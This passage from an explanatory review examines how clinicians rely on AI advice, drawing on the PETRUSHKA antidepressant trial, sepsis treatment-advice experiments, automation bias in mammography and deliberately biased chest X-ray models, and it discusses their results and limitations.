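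Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how the tool turns these answers into a ranking. Two sources of data supply different parts of each prediction. The records of 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine show how someone with given characteristics tends to do on that drug. Randomized trials then show how other drugs compare with it. For symptoms after eight weeks, the calculation is

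predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine.

An error in the fluoxetine prediction shifts every drug's score by the same amount, so it does not change how the drugs rank by expected symptoms. That ranking depends on the trial data from about 40,000 people. It can differ between patients because the model lets the drugs' relative effects vary with factors such as age and initial severity.

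The tool predicts dropout differently. It starts from the patient's risk of stopping fluoxetine and multiplies the odds by a ratio for each other drug. For example, if a drug's ratio were 1.5, a patient with a 10% risk on fluoxetine would have a 14% risk on that drug, and a patient with a 40% risk would have a 50% risk. The gap is 4 points for the first patient and 10 for the second, but fluoxetine has the lower risk for both. Because the ratios are the same for everyone, the order of the drugs by dropout risk is also the same. Patients' overall rankings can still differ because of the symptom predictions, the size of these gaps and the side effects each patient wants to avoid.

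In the tool's first version, symptoms, dropout and side effects each counted for a third of a drug's overall score. Patients could choose which side effects mattered to them, but could not give side effects as a whole more weight than recovery. The sliders that Kleinerman and colleagues tested with physicians did allow that trade-off.

The clinician and patient discuss the result and make the final choice together. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) describes the program as selecting three preferred drugs.

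### The 2026 PETRUSHKA trial

In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) randomized 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA decision-support system or usual care. In the main analysis of 493 patients, 41 of 241 (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped the prescribed antidepressant by eight weeks, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88).

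The tool therefore kept about one more patient in ten on the prescribed drug. Fewer patients stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%), which accounts for about six of the ten percentage points. This is consistent with the tool's inclusion of questions about what patients want to avoid.

The evidence that the tool improved symptoms is weaker than the evidence that it helped patients stay on their drug. At eight weeks, the groups' symptoms did not differ significantly. At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group rated their depression at an average of 7.1 on a 27-point questionnaire, compared with 9.2 in usual care. These averages come from 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomized. The patients also knew whether a tool had helped choose their drug, which may have made them more hopeful. According to Psychiatric News Alert, raters who did not know the patients'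 groups found no significant difference in symptoms at either time. Cipriani and colleagues list the missing data and the lack of double blinding as limitations.

Knowing that a tool had personalized the prescription could also have affected the main result. A patient who believes a drug suits her may put up with two weeks of nausea that would otherwise have made her stop taking it.

#### How far prescriptions changed

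Doctors in the two groups prescribed very different drugs, as Psychiatric News Alert reports.

| PETRUSHKA group | Share | Usual care group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 29% | Sertraline | 52% |
| Escitalopram | 28% | Citalopram | 15% |
| Vortioxetine | 24% | Fluoxetine | 9% |

The three leading drugs in the PETRUSHKA group made up 81% of its prescriptions. In usual care, the same drugs made up at most 24%, because sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine made up 76%. Random assignment should have made the two groups of patients similar, so at least about 57% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group received a different drug than they would have without the tool.

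In the experiment with 220 clinicians, however, advice barely changed the average quality of choices. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Most of the doctors in the PETRUSHKA trial worked in primary care, where many clinicians know few drugs well. Their patients sat beside them and had just helped produce the ranking. The doctors had also agreed to try one particular tool, whereas each recommendation in the experiment supposedly came from a different model.

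The totals do not show how often prescriptions matched the ranking, because a doctor who chose the second-ranked drug over the first may still have prescribed mirtazapine or escitalopram. They also do not show how much of the benefit came from personalizing the predictions. If three drugs suit most patients better than sertraline, advising doctors to start with one of them might have produced much of the benefit. A third group whose doctors received only that advice would have tested this.

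#### Primary care and psychiatry

PETRUSHKA's benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their antidepressant with the tool and 28% without it. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. The trial's researchers suggest this is because psychiatrists know more drugs and already tailor their choices. In an editorial on the trial, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon says that patients who see a specialist may also be more motivated to continue whatever treatment they receive.

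Both explanations are plausible, but the trial hardly tests them. The primary care figures cover 460 of the 493 patients. Among the other 33, five of 15 stopped the drug with PETRUSHKA and three of 18 without it. These numbers are too small to show whether the tool helped, harmed or made no difference in psychiatry.

The University of Oxford (2026) announced the trial as the first to show that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective. The AID-ME team had already claimed better remission in 2025, though from a much smaller trial. Cipriani was more cautious in an interview with HCPLive (2026), warning against automatically trusting any tool because predictions may not hold for people unlike those in the data they are based on.

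### What outcome trials can show about reliance

Unlike a vignette experiment, an outcome trial measures a tool's net effect on patients, including any harm from its mistakes. But it cannot separate how clinicians respond to good advice from how they respond to bad advice, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the Aifred system estimates that a patient has a 45% chance of remission on escitalopram, and she does not remit. The estimate may have been accurate, since 55 of 100 such patients would be expected not to remit. Her outcome also does not show whether another drug would have been better.

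A trial measures the baseline and the overall result with the tool, but not the separate results with correct advice (C) and wrong advice (W) that the break-even formula uses, or how often the advice was correct. In the PETRUSHKA trial, about 73% of patients stayed on their drug without the tool and 83% with it. Suppose that 80% of the tool's recommendations were correct. If the wrong ones did no harm, W would be 73%, and C would have to be 85.5% to produce the overall result. If they lowered W to 53%, C would have to be 90.5%. The trial result fits both cases equally well, although clinicians in the second case would need much better protection against wrong advice.

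Errors may also be less dangerous in these tools than in the experiment with 220 clinicians. Benrimoh and colleagues limited the Aifred model mainly to common first-line drugs so that a patient who received a wrong recommendation would still get an accepted treatment. If a tool seldom makes dangerous errors, a trial of it provides little evidence about whether doctors would catch them.

Each tool also changed several things at once. PETRUSHKA gave doctors a ranking, led them to ask about side effects, and involved patients in the decision. Patients who help choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it, regardless of what the ranking contains. A trial could isolate the ranking's effect by having both groups discuss side effects in the same way and showing the ranking to only one.

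Comparing patients whose doctors followed the tool with patients whose doctors overrode it would not show whether the advice helped. In ADeSS, the advice sometimes went unused because the patient had not reported symptoms or did not want to change drugs. Such patients might do worse for reasons unrelated to the advice, which would make the tool look better than it was. In other clinics, doctors might override the tool mainly for patients they knew well, who might do better anyway, and this would make the tool look worse than it was.

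Future trials could ask doctors to record their intended prescription before they see the tool's ranking. This would show how often the tool changes their minds and in which direction, but not whether a particular change was for the better. Researchers cannot ethically test that by deliberately giving doctors bad advice about real patients, so they still need experiments with vignettes or past cases, where they know which recommendations are wrong and no patient takes the drug.

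## Intensive care doctors and treatment advice for sepsis

In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so low that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid, which fills the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. If fluid builds up, they may later remove some of it with a diuretic. They revise these decisions every few hours and can often see within an hour or two whether a treatment is working, whereas a psychiatrist waits weeks to see whether an antidepressant is working. But in both cases, several plans can be defensible for the same patient.

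One such patient appears in two of the studies below under the invented name Esther Goldberg. She is 87 and has pneumonia and a newly irregular heartbeat. Her mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is 58 mmHg; doctors usually aim for about 65. Fluid might raise her blood pressure but could collect in her lungs, which are already getting worse. A vasopressor could make her heart rhythm more irregular. The doctors who treated the real patient gave a diuretic and no vasopressor. Many of the doctors who later considered her case were undecided between fluid and a vasopressor.

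International guidelines recommend at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 liters for a 70 kg patient. According to *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol of a trial of fluids and vasopressors, the evidence for this is poor, and the recommendation was downgraded to "weak" in 2021. *Fluids in sepsis*, a review, describes the CLOVERS trial, which compared two strategies in 1,563 patients. In one group, doctors used vasopressors first and gave about 2.1 liters less fluid over 24 hours than in the other. By 90 days, 14.0% of the vasopressor-first group and 14.9% of the other group had died before going home.

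The choice can matter for an individual patient even when average outcomes are similar. Extra fluid may save some patients and harm about as many others, and different groups probably need different approaches, according to the review. A useful tool would have to tell these patients apart, but as with antidepressants, nobody knows how a patient would have done on the other plan.

### Taking up part of a recommendation

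In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 clinicians from one US hospital system to think aloud while making decisions about four real patients shown on a screen. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior doctors in the unit), three were fellows (doctors completing specialist training), and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

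The advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 model that the researchers retrained on newer records. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses that it associates with the best survival. Clinicians treated their first patient without advice. For the second they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third they also saw a feature-based explanation. For the fourth, the display added a bar chart comparing five treatments and showing how often doctors had used each one for similar patients.

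On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the feature-based explanation than without it (p = 0.018). But everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of this difference may come from growing familiarity with the tool.

The displays made little difference to decisions. For each of two treatments, clinicians chose whether to increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Their choices matched the AI's on both treatments about 42% of the time with advice, compared with 33% without it. These rates are a weak measure of the advice's influence. The researchers had picked moments when the model's recommendations differed from what doctors had usually done, but in two of the four cases the advice was in the same direction as the choice of most attending physicians in the study.

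The recordings of clinicians' reasoning are more informative. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they used the advice. In the table, the partial uptake column is each group's total minus the other two columns.

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions unaffected by advice | Took up part | Took up all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
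| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The largest group "negotiated", accepting some aspects of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One physician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another already planned to give fluid and was glad to let the AI set the amount. A third had wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluid after the bar chart showed that few doctors had done the same.

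Negotiation, in which clinicians took up part of the advice, was the most common pattern among clinicians, but it occurred in only about 15 of the 72 decisions. The advice had no visible effect on 45 decisions. Seniority did not explain the differences among clinicians, since both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians.

Many objections concerned details that an experienced doctor could easily judge. The model sometimes recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The developers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and because patients received little fluid in most four-hour periods, even the higher groups contained small doses. Eleven clinicians said they would first collect information that the model lacked, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart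 improved the circulation. Eight expected the AI to follow the guidelines. The physicians interviewed by Mansi and colleagues similarly wanted to compare a tool's advice with guidelines.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians who negotiated saw several plausible next steps and overrode the advice for specific reasons. The study could not test whether their decisions were better, since it had no standard for a good choice. Combining two reasonable plans can also produce a bad one. For example, if the AI recommends a vasopressor and less fluid, and a doctor reduces the fluid but delays the vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure may stay dangerously low.

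### Measuring how far advice moves a dose

Experiments that record exact doses can detect when doctors move only partway towards a recommendation, which a count of accepted recommendations would miss. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. When doctors saw an AI suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. The difference was 85 ml an hour when they also saw a feature-based explanation, so the explanation added no further influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Because the averages count changes in both directions, they show that advice changed prescriptions, but not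 that every change was towards the AI's dose.

Some of the same researchers later used a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a team member playing the nurse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They asked 38 doctors to prescribe for six patients before and after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two patients by recommending extreme over- or underdosing. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92%, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

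Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, although doctors were much more willing to stop the unsafe advice. If, for example, a doctor first prescribed 100 ml an hour and then moved a fifth of the way towards the recommendation, a recommendation of 150 ml would lead to a dose of 110 ml, and an unsafe one of 500 ml would lead to 180 ml. A doctor could therefore reject a dangerous recommendation and still give a higher dose because of it. The result does not prove that this happened, because a study of 38 doctors could easily miss a difference in the scores.

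### A model that did less well in complex cases

The influence formula counts a partial shift as weaker acceptance. But if the advice is poor, a plan between the doctor's and the AI's may be better than either. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues examined this possibility in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (preprint, October 2026). They used a newer model and had a panel of experts score the decisions.

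For each patient, the model finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by treatment and calculates the share of patients in each group who died in the hospital. It recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (a diuretic, no fluid, up to a liter or more than a liter) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several).

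This method can make withholding treatment look safer than it is, because doctors tend to give less treatment to patients who are already recovering. Suppose that 40 of the 100 similar patients received a vasopressor and 12 of them died, while 20 received neither fluid nor a vasopressor and three died. The model would rank no treatment above a vasopressor, because 15% died rather than 30%, even if doctors had withheld treatment because those patients looked better. The researchers matched patients on severity, which reduces the problem, but the records may omit what a doctor noticed at the bedside. The paper's illustration of the tool shows advice to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

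#### The test on past patients

The team first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients whom it had not seen in training. Their doctors had not used the model, so the researchers gave more weight to patients who happened to have received the treatments it would have recommended. In simplified form, each patient's weight is

w = (probability of the actual treatments under the model's policy) / (probability under the doctors' policy).

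The estimated value of the model's policy is the weighted average Σwr / Σw, where r is a score for the patient's outcome. The score was mainly +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in severity. The table shows how much higher or lower the model's policy scored than the doctors' actual decisions. The groups below the first row overlap.

| Patients | Number | Model minus doctors | 95% interval |
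|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| High severity score | 1,819 | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The model did better than the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in three of the four groups the researchers considered complex. The intervals for these three groups all include zero, so the test does not show that the model was worse than the doctors there. In the first two complex groups, its performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse than among the remaining patients. There was no such drop among the most severely ill patients, which suggests that the model has trouble with conflicting information rather than with severe illness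 itself.

Even the overall advantage is uncertain, because the test relies on the same kind of records as the model. If patients who received little treatment did well because they were already recovering, the model would recommend little treatment too often, and the test would overestimate the benefit of following its advice.

Two of the complex groups depend on the model's output, so software could identify patients in those groups in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging these patients and presenting the advice differently. A designer could also withhold the advice.

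### The experiment with 228 physicians

The team then tested the model's advice on six complex cases, which they chose from real records and rewrote as vignettes. They emailed critical care physicians across the United States, and 228 completed the experiment between October and December 2025. Of these, 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years, and 78% called themselves experts in treating sepsis. Most worked at academic hospitals.

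Each physician chose a plan for the next four hours for at least four of the patients and could continue with the other two. Depending on the case, there were 14 to 16 plans, including some conditional ones, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The survey software randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats:

- One recommended treatment, the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
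- Options to consider, a list of two or three plans with low estimated risk.
- Options to avoid, a list of one to three plans with the highest estimated risk.

The two lists were meant to give physicians more room to reason for themselves and so protect them from poor advice. Every physician also treated one randomly chosen patient without advice, as a baseline.

Five critical care physicians with 15 to 22 years of experience had scored every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. Where their scores differed by more than three points, they discussed the plan and agreed on a score. Otherwise the researchers took the median. This method handles disagreement better than taking the most common rating, as Jacobs and colleagues did for antidepressants. A plan counted as "optimal" if no other plan for the same case scored higher.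 In some cases the highest score was 5, so even the best plan was only somewhat likely to help.

| Format | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

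None of the formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). Its confidence interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would normally indicate a significant result, but the p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons. The single recommendation produced significantly more optimal choices than showing options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). It also produced more than showing options to consider, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

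The evidence is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores. The researchers later replaced it with the share of optimal choices because that was easier to interpret. In the preregistered analysis, the single recommendation still did better than options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049). Its odds ratio against no advice fell to 1.22, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67. Another analysis found a significant benefit over no advice, but it used a looser standard for a good choice and adjusted for the quality of the advice.

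#### Good results from poor advice

Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose an optimal plan more than half the time. They would have done far worse by always following it, since it was optimal in only about two of the six cases. The break-even accuracy was about 68% in the antidepressant experiment. Here, the observed averages would put it below 32% if good advice helps more than poor advice. The true threshold could be higher, since the improvement over the baseline may be due to chance.

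The two experiments used different kinds of bad advice. For their wrong recommendations, Jacobs and colleagues chose drugs that conflicted with something in the patient's history. In the sepsis experiment, a recommendation counted as poor if the panel preferred another plan, even if that plan was just one step away.

### Advice adaptation on the treatment grid

Sivaraman and colleagues use the term "advice adaptation" for this kind of change, in which a physician turns a recommendation into a similar plan instead of accepting or rejecting it. To measure it, they arranged the plans on a grid and called a plan "adjacent" to the AI's if it was the same on one treatment and one step away on the other. In this simplified example, which leaves out the conditional plans, the AI recommends up to a liter of fluid and one vasopressor.

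| Vasopressors | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 liter | More than 1 liter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |
| One | Other | Adjacent | **Mentioned by AI** | Adjacent |
| Several | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |

Physicians given a single recommendation chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which by itself looks like overreliance.

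The share of physicians who chose an adjacent plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good (p = 0.003) and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09). The difference between the two changes was significant. For Margaret Kim, a patient with a kidney infection, the share choosing a conditional vasopressor plan rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have recommended that plan, because its 12 options did not include conditional treatment.

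When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than more distant plans (odds ratio 48.4, 95% interval 13.6 to 172.6). For example, if 3% of the more distant plans were optimal, this odds ratio would mean that 60% of the adjacent ones were. This explains how physicians could move towards a poor recommendation and still end up with a good plan.

The researchers conclude that physicians adapted advice selectively, depending on its quality. But the same pattern could arise if physicians moved one step towards whatever the AI recommended, whether or not they recognized poor advice. Without advice, nearly half chose a plan next to the good recommendations. One step would bring them to the recommended plan itself, so the share of adjacent choices would fall. Fewer started next to the poor recommendations. One step would bring those who started two steps away to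 an adjacent plan, so the share of adjacent choices would rise.

The difference matters because moving one step towards the advice helps only if the best plan lies in that direction. Only about four of the six cases had a poor single recommendation, and in those cases the panel's preferred plans were often next to it. If the recommendation were on the far side of the grid from the best plan, the same habit would do harm. The researchers compared different physicians with and without advice, so they could not see whether anyone changed a plan. They could test the two explanations by recording each physician's plan before showing the advice.

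#### What the lists did

The lists produced fewer useful adaptations. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice. When the list was poor, the share was 17.8%, compared with 1.8% without advice, so some physicians chose plans that physicians rarely chose without advice.

Listing options to avoid could help little when the warnings were right, because only 5.2% of these experienced physicians would have chosen the bad plans without aid. The warnings left that share almost unchanged. When the list wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of physicians choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1% (p = 0.015).

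### Why one recommendation may have worked better than a list

Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation worked better because it was simple. Physicians could read it quickly and focus on the patient, whereas a list made them compare plans and guess why the AI had chosen them. Some physicians' comments support this. One was frustrated to see opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Another thought longer about the patient because the AI felt like someone watching over their decision. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan (p = 0.019).

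However, the comments are weak evidence. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said that the AI made them think harder about the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. The experiment did not measure attention or mental effort, and the paper gives the median time per case, 106 seconds, only for all physicians together. Eye-tracking could test the explanation. If it is right, physicians with a single recommendation should spend more of their time on the patient's data and less on the AI's output. Physicians rated the three formats about equally easy to use, so the ratings do not support the idea that the lists took more effort.

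The content of the advice may also have mattered. The list of options always included the recommended plan, but it also included others that could call for opposite actions, so a physician could find support for a plan they already favored. A single plan that conflicts with the physician's own gives a clearer reason to reconsider. The five-drug list in the antidepressant experiment also offered alternatives, but no group there saw only the top drug for comparison.

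After collecting the data, the researchers added the exploratory analysis of adjacent plans to explain the main result. Its findings would need to be replicated with new cases, especially because six vignettes are a small sample of the situations in which a sepsis model gives poor advice. The cases were also deliberately difficult. If a tool were right most of the time, physicians who habitually adjusted its advice might make good plans worse.

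Each vignette showed a patient at a single moment. In practice, a doctor could give half a liter of fluid, check the response and abandon the plan an hour later, which might correct a bad decision before it did much harm. The panel's scores also don't measure whether patients would have survived more often. The findings come from a preprint and may not yet have been peer reviewed.

### Which information doctors use

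Sivaraman and colleagues explained in their position paper that they started looking for other ways to help clinicians after the 2023 study found that the AI's recommendations often clashed with clinicians' expectations. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports the result of that search. The researchers joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, then asked 25 fellows to think aloud about four complex patients. Each fellow saw three of seven displays, which combined eight kinds of information, or "cues". All four patients reappeared in the experiment with 228 physicians.

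Software may influence a decision just by naming an option that the doctor had overlooked. One patient, Richard Sullivan, had received a lot of fluid and needed increasing help to breathe. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display that mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Some of the displays mentioned diuretics without recommending them.

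Fellows also used information about what was unusual in a case. One display showed that Deborah Walker had a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid, although her latest heart scan was normal. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked more closely at her heart function, decided that the old problem had resolved and became more willing to give fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a liter. But a list of the features that Deborah and the other patients shared with similar patients had no observable effect. Feature-based explanations can repeat what a doctor already knows, which may be one reason why clinicians in other studies found them unhelpful.

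Comparisons between plans were most useful to fellows who were undecided. Several followed the plan with the lower predicted risk, and when the AI showed no difference, some felt free to do what they usually did. An overall risk score for the patient mainly helped fellows decide whether to gather more information. They disagreed about which outcome the score should predict. One thought only survival mattered, while another focused more on getting the patient off vasopressors.

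Fellows rarely accepted a plan that contradicted their first assessment. When they did, they had usually found their own explanation for the surprising advice. One fellow could not see why the AI favored stopping both fluids and vasopressors for Deborah, then realized that her sedative might be lowering her blood pressure and heart rate. The fellow still gave some fluid but planned to stop treatment if Deborah improved. The primary care clinicians in the co-design study more often abandoned output that surprised them. Intensive care doctors may find it easier to explain surprising advice because they have far more measurements to check an explanation against.

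Other doctors' choices also influenced the fellows. In four cases, fellows rejected their own plan after seeing that few others had chosen it. Most doctors had not given a vasopressor to the patients who most closely matched Esther Goldberg, and all the fellows who saw this gave her fluid. Seeing what others chose could stop a doctor from making an unusual mistake, but it could also discourage a good but uncommon plan. In the later experiment, unaided physicians chose an optimal plan for these kinds of patients less than half the time, so the most popular treatment was not a reliable guide to the best one.

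The think-aloud study identified information that can change a doctor's mind, but it did not score the fellows' decisions, so it cannot show which changes were improvements. Only five or six fellows saw each display for a given patient. The later experiment tested only recommendations and lists, so it does not show whether pointing out an unusual finding, such as Deborah's old valve disease, would lead to better treatment than recommending a plan.

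## Wrong suggestions in medical imaging, with and without explanations

In the antidepressant and sepsis experiments, specialist panels decided what counted as a good choice. Most cases in medical imaging have a reference diagnosis that depends less on opinion. A biopsy can show whether a breast lump is cancer, and a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) was probably normal if the woman is still free of cancer years later. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used two years of follow-up to tell healthy women from women with cancer. With a reference diagnosis, researchers can count errors and see whether the software, the radiologist or both made them.

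Test sets still differ from ordinary work. Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers include extra cancers to get enough errors to analyze. Half of the women in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' set had cancer, whereas radiologists working without AI in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, found five cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists may treat a suggestion differently when they expect cancer in half of the cases than when they expect it to be rare.

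### Ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

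| Experience | Radiologists | Graded correctly with correct suggestions | Graded correctly with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures of about 80% show how radiologists did with correct suggestions, so they are not baselines for how radiologists would have done on their own. Wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 50 percentage points if they would have graded 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, but by only 20 points if they would have graded 40% correctly.

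The copying model from the antidepressant experiment gives a rough estimate of f, the share of suggestions copied. This share is about 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced, compared with 8.5% for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. Dividing each radiologist group's accuracy with wrong suggestions by 1 − f gives estimated baseline accuracies of about 49%, 57% and 72%, respectively.

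By these estimates, wrong suggestions lowered the three groups' accuracy by 30, 32 and 27 points. Very experienced radiologists copied wrong suggestions less often, but they would have graded more mammograms correctly without them. The estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, and nobody can check the estimates without unaided readings.

#### What the first ten suggestions did

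The opening run gave radiologists good reason to trust the system. A standard way to estimate a success rate from a few observations is to add one success and one failure to the record. For a radiologist who agreed with all ten suggestions, this gives the system an estimated accuracy of 11/12, or about 92%. After the opening run, the system was right only 70% of the time. Some of the copying was therefore a sensible response to misleading evidence, at least until the radiologist had noticed a few errors. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this expectation by attributing each antidepressant recommendation to a different model, which may be one reason their clinicians copied much less.

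RSNA also reports that the radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less, or they may have got used to the interface.

#### Why the drop may be different in practice

Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the grades. The Dratsch experiment also required the exact BI-RADS category, so some of the errors might have made little difference to a patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents, instead grouped the grades by what they mean for the patient's care, so a 4 in place of a 5 still counted as correct.

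At least one of these differences could make a wrong suggestion more dangerous in practice than in the experiment. A tool that is wrong on one image in 50 will cause fewer errors overall than one that is wrong on 15, but a radiologist who has just seen 49 good suggestions may be less likely to catch the bad one.

### Biased models and heatmaps

Dratsch told RSNA that teaching users about a system's reasoning might reduce automation bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the related idea that an explanation can help clinicians notice when a model is reasoning badly. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes that included chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was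 to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The first two vignettes had no AI output and served as the baseline. The next six showed predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored layer over the X-ray that marked the areas the prediction was based on. The table's percentages for vignettes with AI output are the baseline plus or minus the published changes.

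| AI output | Accuracy without a heatmap | Accuracy with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models did more harm than may be apparent from the table. Each judgment was in effect a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score about 50%. The clinicians started 23 points above that and dropped 11.3 points, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

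Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm. However, the top of the interval is more than half the loss, so a useful benefit is still possible. Even with heatmaps, clinicians did much worse with a biased model than on their own.

The break-even calculation is similarly uncertain. If standard output counts as good advice and biased output as bad, then without heatmaps the tool must give good advice about 80% of the time (11.3 / (2.9 + 11.3)) to match the baseline. With heatmaps, the figure is about 67% (9.1 / (4.4 + 9.1)). This would be a large improvement if real, but it comes from two small differences that could be due to chance. The standard model also made some mistakes, so these percentages are not quite the shares of correct predictions.

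The heatmaps may have failed because they were hard to interpret. For the model biased by age, they highlighted areas of low bone density. To see the problem, a clinician had to notice that the model was using the bones, remember that old people have less dense bones, and conclude that the model was responding to age. Telling clinicians that the prediction was high because the patient was over 80 would have saved those steps. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them.

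### A box on the image or a comparison image

A 2022 experiment with 220 American physicians compared two other kinds of explanation. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents. These physicians were a different group from the 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants.

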